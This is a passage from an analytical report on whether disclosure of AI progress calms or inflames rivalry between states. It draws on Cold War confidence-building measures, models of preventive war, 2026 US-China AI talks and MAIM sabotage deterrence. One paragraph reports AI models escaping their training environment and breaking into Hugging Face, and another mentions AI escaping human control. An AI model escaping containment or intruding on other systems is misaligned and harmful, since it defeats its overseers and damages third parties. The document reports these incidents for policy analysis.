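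Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about German progress was part of the reason the Americans put speed ahead of safety. They also quote Albert Einstein, who had signed the letter that warned Roosevelt about a possible German bomb in 1939. Had he known that the Germans would fail, he said, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." (They describe this as a letter to Roosevelt, but their source is a Newsweek article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death.)

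Ignorance did drive a race in this case, and Germany had made much less progress than American officials feared. But Germany could hardly have reassured them. The two countries were at war, and no American official would have relied on a statement from Hitler's government that it had no significant bomb programme. Only physical evidence could settle the matter, and it came in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg that showed how little they had achieved.

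By then, learning that Germany had given up on a bomb made little difference. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after he found out, but almost everyone else stayed. The project had its factories and staff, and there was still a war with Japan to finish. As with the American missile programme after 1961, the government got the good news after it had committed itself. If Washington had known the truth in June 1942, it might have built the bomb more slowly, but it was already confident that a bomb would work, which was a reason to want one whatever Germany did.

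### Iraq's missing weapons

Saddam Hussein's government had the opposite problem in 2003, because it had to prove that it no longer had weapons it once had. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's chemical arsenal. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its other banned weapons, without witnesses or good records. It also denied for four years that it had ever made biological weapons. Its declaration in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons left was essentially true, but American officials did not believe it. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles.

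Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the American search for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had needed to show they were gone so that the United Nations would lift its sanctions. But Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to think he might still have some. A public disclosure reaches every rival at once, so it may reassure one while showing another that the country is weak.

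Some historians doubt that Saddam was bluffing. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied captured Iraqi records, argues that his officials largely tried to comply after the early 1990s but feared that admitting to earlier lies would bring more punishment. If she is right, the main obstacle to disclosure was Iraq's past deception, because each new admission gave inspectors another reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding more.

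It is also uncertain whether better proof would have prevented the invasion. Inspectors returned in November 2002, had wide access and found no stockpiles, yet the war began before they could finish. The American government wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons too. Iraq's ambiguity made it easier to argue for war, but the inspections show that information may fail to reassure a government that has nearly made up its mind.

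### When the rival is right to worry

Germany and Iraq were both weaker than their enemies feared, but a leading AI project may be as far ahead as its rivals suspect. An honest account of its capabilities would then confirm their fears, and it would not limit how the project's government could use its future power.

Transparency might still keep the peace by discouraging the project in the first place. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes a model he built with Alexandre Debs in which a state can invest in weapons that would rapidly change the balance of power. If everyone can see the decision, the state knows the investment would provoke an attack, so it does not invest. Preventive war happens in the model only when rivals are uncertain about what the state has decided.

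This is not much comfort to people running an AI project already under way, because the peace in the model depends on giving up the investment. AI also fits the model imperfectly. Private companies are building it for paying customers, and a government might be unable or unwilling to stop them even if it feared an attack. The model also requires rivals who are able and willing to carry out an effective attack. Proposals to use sabotage as a standing deterrent try to meet this condition.

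In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could instead keep its lead and credibly promise not to abuse it. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They model a game between a leading state and its rival, in which only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. The leader first sends a costly signal of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

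Suppose war costs each side 20, and dominating the rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The leader then can't prove its good intentions by spending money it can never recover. A restrained leader would pay at most 20 to avoid war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120, since it would also gain the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader will pay any sum that a restrained one will, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

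A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise works better. If the penalty for trampling is greater than 100, even an aggressive leader does best to hold back. The rival doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive, because the penalty changes what the leader will do.

Such a penalty is hard to arrange. A state with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation or about sums of money that seem large today. Its leaders could also change, or become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. If the rival would lose 100 by being trampled and 20 by going to war, the model predicts that it will attack once it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%.

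That chance depends on three things that Patell and Guest say a rival may doubt: whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose a rival puts these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it. The overall chance is 10%, so the rival holds back. If an impressive disclosure raises the first two figures to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 32% and the rival attacks. To prevent this, the leader would have to persuade the rival that the chance of the leader abusing its advantage was below about 25%. If the disclosure instead showed that progress was slow, and the first two figures fell to 30%, the overall chance would be under 4% without any promise from the leader.

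Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps that might together reassure rivals, though each is weak alone. The US government could ensure that the documents defining how AI systems should behave call for respect for other countries' sovereignty. Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. The most convincing guarantee would be AI that cannot or will not help violate anyone's rights, but a rival would have to verify this for every system it knew about and rule out secret ones.

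Some of these steps could backfire, because promising not to abuse a capability can signal that the capability is feasible. Patell and Guest note that limiting the secrecy of classified AI weapons programmes, or amending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, might suggest that such weapons were close.

They conclude that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, credible restraint would be very difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if rivals have realistic doubts about this, because a small increase in confidence in US restraint may then be enough to prevent war, and the promise might have to last only until the rivals catch up. The leader therefore has a reason to offer restraint early, before its own successes remove those doubts.

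### Would a government go to war over AI?

The game overstates the appeal of preventive war because, in it, an attack always stops the leader from gaining its advantage. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that any government would attack. Eliminating a foreign AI programme may be impossible. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centres would mean war between two nuclear powers, China and the United States. It is hard to imagine either country risking that to stop an activity that looks harmless. Some analysts also think spying would make any advantage short-lived. Fearon himself, in a later essay that Rendall and his co-authors cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from attacks made possible by superintelligent AI.

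But states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent, and with it any means of resisting, might take a similar risk. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

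The reasons to doubt that a rival would attack are stronger for now, mainly because nuclear retaliation would be so destructive and an attack so uncertain to succeed. Disclosure does little to change either, but it can undermine two of the other reasons: officials don't believe in superintelligence, and AI development seems harmless. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would undermine both. A government that still ruled out war could respond with sabotage or a hurried AI programme of its own.

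Rendall and colleagues point out that uncertainty is also dangerous. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and existing tests are imprecise. Secret cyberattacks might also have weakened one side without its knowledge. Two governments could therefore each enter a crisis expecting to win, as Russia and Japan nearly did in 1904. Better information about existing military capabilities would reduce this danger even if it did not ease fears about future ones.

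### Watching the competitor that is behind

Information about the laggard may be more useful than information about the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, posted December 2025, revised May 2026) models two states racing to deploy human-level AI, where a disaster caused by either would hurt both equally. Suppose a state loses 10 by deploying, and deployment has an even chance of success or disaster. Success is worth 60 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, while in a disaster each loses 100. The first to deploy loses 30 on average, but a state that lets its rival go first loses 50, so each state would rather deploy first despite the expected loss.

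In this example, a state will race once the prize is worth more than 20, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". A worse disaster enlarges this region, because it makes deployment less worthwhile without giving either state a reason to let the other go first.

Tan argues that reliable monitoring could help the leader avoid this trap. If the leader can confirm that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, it can wait and work on safety until deployment is worthwhile in itself. But a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits.

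Tan's equations compare the two states' payoffs only at the moment of deployment and do not include monitoring, so this part of his argument is informal reasoning rather than a result of the model. Monitoring also requires the laggard to be open. If only the leader discloses its progress, it risks prompting the late rush without learning how much time it has. And the leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts, so monitoring would not give an American company much time if the best Chinese models are only months behind.

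### Three statements about AI that builds AI

In 2026 three leading American companies described how much AI was speeding up their own research. A foreign government would care because faster research could bring a decisive advantage sooner, and that government might not distinguish the companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite a study that found Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. How a government would react to the three companies' statements can only be inferred.

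Anthropic's statement, the 4 June report *When AI builds itself*, is the most alarming of the three. According to Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company said AI was writing 80% of its code and the length of tasks its models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Goldstein reads the report as a warning that AI capable of improving itself, and perhaps of escaping human control, could be two years away. In Bas and Coe's model, a short estimated time to completion makes a preventive attack more likely.

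The report also said that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, which might reassure a government about Anthropic's intentions. But Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if several leading developers in different countries stopped together and each could verify that the others had too. It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued might take the lead. Goldstein notes that the report never mentioned China. A suspicious official in Beijing could take it as an opening for talks, or as evidence that an American promise to pause would be nearly impossible to check.

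Google DeepMind's October statement should be the most calming. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good result from one of its models to more computing power and investment. An official who believed this would conclude there was more time than Anthropic's report suggested.

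The statement is also fairly believable, because investors would probably have preferred to hear that progress was accelerating. But a company worried about regulation or foreign sabotage might have said the same thing. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two remarks may be compatible, but a foreign analyst could reasonably give more weight to the later, more worrying one.

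OpenAI's report of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, could support either reaction. The company estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. These figures suggest OpenAI still needed its researchers for much of the work, which is reassuring. But the overall success rate had doubled from 23% in March, and the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A military planner would probably pay more attention to the trend and the target date than to the failures.

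The detailed figures make OpenAI's report more informative than a general claim, but the company still chose the tasks and did the measuring. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled should carry more weight abroad, since it came from outsiders with access to internal data. It is also more worrying than anything Google DeepMind said in October. Independent checking makes a disclosure easier to believe, and therefore more alarming if the leader really is speeding up.

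## Open Skies and military confidence-building measures

Governments that distrust each other's statements can still exchange information that both can check. Cold War rivals did this through *confidence-building measures*, which are agreed exchanges of information, notice or access meant to reduce fear and misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Khrushchev dismissed the first ambitious proposal within hours of hearing it, and the measures took decades to develop.

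### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Each could then see whether the other was preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, seemed interested, but that afternoon Khrushchev told Eisenhower the plan was a way to spy on the Soviet Union.

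Khrushchev had a point, because Soviet officials could learn a great deal about American bases and factories from maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, whereas American planners did not know where many of their bombers' targets were. Equal access can produce a very unequal exchange in such a case. Suppose, using invented figures, that each country had 100 important military sites, and that the Soviet Union had already found 90 of the American sites but the United States had found only 30 of the Soviet ones. Mutual flights would have given the Soviet Union 10 new locations and the United States 70.

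Soviet secrecy also hid weakness. That same month, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few long-range bombers past foreign visitors more than once at an air show, which helped persuade American analysts that it had many. Regular aerial photography would have shown how few there were.

In May the Soviet government had itself proposed stationing inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. They would have noticed an army gathering for an attack but seen little else. In October Eisenhower said he would accept the inspectors as well as the flights, but Moscow still refused the flights. He later said he had been sure it would refuse, so his offer was at least partly a bid for public approval. The U-2 began photographing the Soviet Union without permission in 1956, and satellites followed. By the time Moscow agreed to foreign flights, they could reveal far fewer secrets.

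### Giving notice of exercises

European governments made more progress with the narrower problem that an army leaving its barracks for an exercise looks much like one preparing to invade. The Soviet Union and its allies held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 before invading it in August. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to tell one another about their largest exercises in advance. Later agreements in Stockholm and Vienna lowered the thresholds for notification and added inspections.

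| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, as revised in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year in each country, plus visits to check the data each state provides |

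The Helsinki promise was easy to evade. In 1981, while the Polish government was struggling with the Solidarity trade union, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near Poland without giving the number of troops. Some of the most important exercises also fell below the troop threshold. In November 1983 NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which involved too few troops for the Helsinki rules to apply. Some Soviet officials seem to have feared it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how many.

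Under the Stockholm agreement, a government that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, which the host had no right to refuse. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area. American officers carried out the first such inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

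The first Vienna Document, of 1990, added a yearly exchange of information about the organisation, location, manpower and main weapons of each state's forces. It also let any member ask another to explain unusual military activity and expect an answer within 48 hours.

Advance notice of military exercises reassures neighbours and also makes an attack easier to recognise. Suppose a country sees ten large exercises near its border in an average year and has a 1% chance each year of being attacked. If its neighbour never gives notice, about one concentration of troops in 1,000 is the start of an attack. If the neighbour announces 95% of its exercises and would not announce an attack, the country sees an unannounced exercise only once every two years on average, and about one unannounced concentration in 50 is the start of an attack. The country can then worry less about announced exercises and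 take unannounced concentrations much more seriously. An attacker can defeat the system by announcing a fake exercise, which is why the agreements also needed observers and inspectors.

### An Open Skies flight, step by step

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. At its largest, the treaty had 34 members, whose territory stretched from Vancouver to Vladivostok.

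Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, roughly in line with its size. The United States had to accept up to 42, Russia and Belarus 42 between them, Germany 12 and Portugal 2. No state could make more flights than it had to accept. The members agreed each autumn who would fly over whom.

To fly over Russia, Germany had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its crew arrived. Russian officials then inspected the aircraft and its cameras, or insisted that the Germans use a Russian aircraft. The Germans submitted a flight plan, which could cover any part of the country. The Russians could ask for changes for air safety, but could not close an area merely because it was secret. The flight began at least 24 hours after the Germans submitted the plan, with Russian officers on board to watch the equipment.

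Four days' warning gave the host time to move a few vehicles under cover, but not to hide an army. The treaty also limited cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study how the tank works. It limited infrared sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres. The host received a copy of everything the crew collected, and any other member could buy one.

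The members had made more than 1,500 flights by the end of 2019, including about 200 American flights over Russia and 70 Russian flights over the United States. By then the two countries were accusing each other of cheating. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and kept aircraft away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. In September 2019 it refused to let a crew fly over a large military exercise. The United States had restricted some Russian flights in return.

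President Trump took the United States out of the treaty in November 2020. Besides the violations, his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, complained that Russia seemed to be using the pictures to choose targets in America and Europe. Khrushchev had feared something similar in 1955. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to Washington. It did not get a guarantee that satisfied it and left in December 2021, as its army massed near Ukraine.

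### How much the measures achieved

Officials who used the treaty often valued it for reasons other than the pictures. The United States had better pictures from its satellites but could not easily show them to other governments. Most members had no spy satellites, but they could discuss Open Skies pictures openly, knowing Russia had the same ones. James Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defense, told a senator in 2018 that staying in the treaty was in the national interest despite Russia's violations. That December, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine, largely to show support.

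It is much harder to show that the measures prevented a war or slowed an arms race, because governments tend to adopt them when relations are already improving. The Helsinki agreement came during détente. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, when tensions were very high, and succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and accepted inspections. Governments signed the first Vienna Document a year after the Berlin Wall fell and the Open Skies treaty three months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Compliance also worsened when relations did. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins warned that enthusiasts were overselling such agreements to regions where the political conditions for them did not exist.

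The measures may still have helped relations improve. After admitting four inspectors to an exercise near Minsk, Soviet generals had less reason to call inspection unthinkable, and four months later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let Americans inspect its missile sites. Hungary and Romania, which were quarrelling over the Hungarian minority in Romania, agreed in 1991 to fly over each other's territory without waiting for the larger treaty. They were not close to war, but their dispute was unresolved, so good relations cannot fully explain the agreement.

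The measures failed most clearly in Russia's attacks on Ukraine. On 26 February 2014, Russia began a surprise exercise with, by its own count, 150,000 troops. The Vienna rules did not require advance notice of exercises that were a surprise to the troops taking part. The next day, armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Ukraine invited unarmed foreign observers under the Vienna rules, but gunmen stopped them from entering Crimea.

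In April 2021, and again in February 2022, Ukraine used the same rules to ask Russia to explain the troops near its border. Russia did not attend the resulting meetings. By then anyone could see the build-up in commercial satellite photographs. On 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador to the organisation that oversees the Vienna rules put the force at 169,000 to 190,000 people.

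Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent wars that start because one side misreads the other, but Russia was not misreading anything. Its refusal to answer was a warning, much like the unannounced exercise in the example above. But even an accurate troop count did not show what Russia intended. French and German officials saw much the same forces as the Americans, and many still doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion, partly because it would do Russia so much harm.

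### Applying the lessons to AI

An Open Skies crew could count tanks, and a hundred tanks are a similar threat whoever owns them. There is much less to photograph in an AI project. Analysts can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from pictures of the building's size, cooling equipment and power supply, but the pictures don't show what the chips are doing.

Suppose two countries have identical data centres. The first uses a tenth of its chips to train a new model and the rest to serve customers, while the second uses half for training and has methods that are a year more advanced. Amodei estimates that the cost of a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, which would mean the second country gets about four times as much from each chip. Its training run would therefore be about 20 times as effective, but photographs of the two data centres would look the same. A chip count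 is useful because it puts a rough upper limit on what a country could train soon, but it doesn't show how capable any model is.

AI would need a substitute for the photograph, such as results from agreed tests. Both sides would run the tests under supervision and report the results without explaining how they had trained their models. Like the 30-centimetre limit, this would limit disclosure to what a system can do, not how it works. The comparison is imperfect because a test score can give a rival a level of performance to match, which a picture of a parked tank does not.

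Making the exchange fair would also be hard. In 1955 the Soviet Union was obviously the more closed country, but in AI each side hides different things. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, while the leading American companies keep theirs on their own computers and hold back the newest. American companies publish long safety reports, while China would probably be reluctant to disclose how many advanced chips it has obtained despite American controls. The Americans would therefore have to reveal more secrets than the Chinese under an agreement that covered only models, and fewer under one that covered only chips. Negotiators might do better to cover some of each. Eisenhower tried a similar combination when he accepted the Soviet inspectors along with his own flights.

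Routine mattered in Europe because a government that flew over Russia every few weeks could observe it without signaling alarm. A yearly exchange of information like the Vienna Document's would be too slow for AI, since developers release new models every few months. Governments could instead announce very large training runs 42 days ahead, as they do with military exercises. Such notice would mean little if a country could split one run between several sites, each below the threshold for notification. NATO has long accused Russia of dividing up its exercises this way.

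Sharing data may be the easiest part of Open Skies to copy when a model is already public. The British and American testing centres assessed Kimi K3 together, and a Chinese laboratory could have repeated their tests on the same model. Other laboratories cannot repeat tests on a model that its developer has not released.

### Proposals for AI

Most existing proposals avoid these difficulties by requiring less. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested several measures for military uses of AI. One was an agreement on encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, under which the two navies stopped some of their more dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. They also suggested that states share methods for testing AI safety, and that nuclear powers promise to keep humans in control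 of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop they held that January. The participants discussed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models and their limits, ways to mark AI-generated content, joint exercises to find models' weaknesses, and shared data and tests. Companies could adopt several of these measures without their governments. Hardly any of the measures would reveal how far ahead the leader is, so they offer little reassurance to a rival government that fears a decisive strategic advantage.

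### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Some former American officials wanted the talks because they could reveal information about the other side, which is why Khrushchev had refused Eisenhower's flights. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, once a senior American diplomat in Beijing, who said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that without it the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them, a remark that would give Chinese officials who read it good reason to say little.

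On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

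Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements together. They match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. It also mentions a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, which is closer to the European measures.

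Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's summary had not mentioned testing.

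Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They remained far apart, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without a human. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted at the end of the month. Because the agreement is a promise about conduct, a rival could hardly verify it from outside.

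| Information | What the two governments have agreed |
|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | To set up a channel; they have published no rule on what to report or when |
| Risks and benefits of AI | To exchange views |
| Methods of testing models before release | Bessent expects an exchange; China's September summary does not include one |
| Human control of major military operations | A shared principle, by Bessent's account, with no published means of checking it |
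| Capabilities of models, numbers of chips, training plans | Nothing in the September statements |

The two countries have agreed to tell each other about some accidents, and perhaps about how they test models, but not about what their best systems can do. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

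Some specialists recommend starting small. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable model, partly because governments lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards and guidelines, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two countries can set up an incident channel without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. If he is right, the channel could be set up before relations improve, although such measures usually come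 afterwards.

Events that summer had shown why a channel might be useful. In July OpenAI models escaped from their training environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. If an American model did this to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message from Washington could correct them if they believed it. But a government behind a real attack would also call it an accident, so the message would need to include evidence that investigators could check, such as records of what the model had done.

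According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. A channel also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

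The companies that would discover most incidents have no announced part in the arrangement. A government knows where its own tanks are, but it may learn of an escaped model only when the developer reports it, which may be late. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel could work as a confidence-building measure but would do little to reduce competition, because companies in both countries would keep seeking an advantage.

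## Watching rival AI projects under the threat of sabotage

Confidence-building measures need the consent of both governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a way to restrain AI projects without that consent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers. They predicted that if a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

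### The threat and the responses

If one country is about to build superintelligence on its own, its rivals have reason to act before the project succeeds, because they are in danger whether or not the country keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it may be able to develop weapons that nobody else can resist, and perhaps to escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this advantage to that of the Spanish conquistadors over the Aztecs. If it loses control, the system could endanger everyone, including the country's allies.

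Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to begin with espionage and covert disruption, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on AI facilities and hostilities that reach beyond AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. They advise governments to explain this sequence to one another beforehand, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The researchers say they are not advocating attacks. They think governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, and want to make the resulting stand-off less dangerous.

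MAIM makes preventive action a standing policy, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Each side therefore has to see the other's progress. A government has little reason to hold back if it expects its project to go unnoticed. It may also attack a data centre that is only running a chatbot if it can't distinguish that from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and cite the Open Skies flights as a precedent.

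If losing the project is the only penalty, the threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state. Suppose a project costs a state 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Starting it makes sense unless the chance that rivals will stop it is above 90%. If rivals notice nine such projects in ten, and their sabotage stops eight in ten of those they notice, that chance is only 72%, so the state goes ahead. If they also inflicted a punishment worth 100 whenever they stopped a project, the threshold would fall to 45% and the state would hold back.

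Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute that often advises the American government, raised this objection soon after the paper appeared. They pointed out that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked by sabotage, so it may as well carry on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours halting the most advanced AI work, also doubts that sabotage could do more than cause delay. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that American and Chinese teams in war games often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them. MIRI concluded that deterrence would probably require broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

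### What a rival can see

*Observability* is how accurately and how soon a rival can tell what stage an AI project has reached. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that MAIM needs much better observability than states are likely to have.

A count of chips or data centres is a poor guide to capability because, as DeepSeek showed, new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much. Such a count can also cause a false alarm. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service.

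If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a laboratory could make a decisive advance before foreign analysts understand what has happened. A government that fears this may decide to act without waiting for better evidence. Its rival may expect an attack and therefore attack first.

In 1949, American officials took 20 days to get from the first filter carrying radioactive dust to a public announcement of the Soviet atomic test. Even with this physical evidence, some senior officials did not want to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman doubts that superintelligence will leave any equivalent trace. He expects people to recognise it gradually, perhaps some time after it exists.

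Analysts would also have to watch many sites at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and there are more in Europe. The United States and China cannot observe each other equally well. Weak security at American companies helps Chinese spies. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but Chinese laboratories are probably harder to penetrate.

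Finally, a spy who can judge how far a project has come may also be able to steal its methods. The project's owners can't know which the spy intends, so they have reason to keep all spies out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a stable threat of sabotage would need an awkward level of security, good enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but poor enough to let rival states watch the project and interfere with it. They think rivals can probably see a good deal now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

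### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested that an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers, should trigger sabotage. MIRI objects that this red line is unclear and that foreign governments couldn't monitor it. Laboratories automate research a little at a time, so they could cross the line without any single step looking like a violation. A model that improves at ordinary programming usually improves at AI research too, and engineers can make it more capable after its main training. Even its developers can't reliably predict how good it will be.

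In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed figures on AI's share of their own work, but each company measured something different. A Chinese analyst who believed all the figures still couldn't tell which company was closest to a recursion.

MIRI also thinks the plan for obtaining inspections is circular. A government is supposed to obtain them by threatening to punish violations, but that threat isn't credible if the government can't detect violations without inspections. It could instead threaten harmless facilities until the rival let inspectors in, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

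The RAND analysts thought this uncertainty would make the arrangement unstable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. He adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

### How often an alarm would be false

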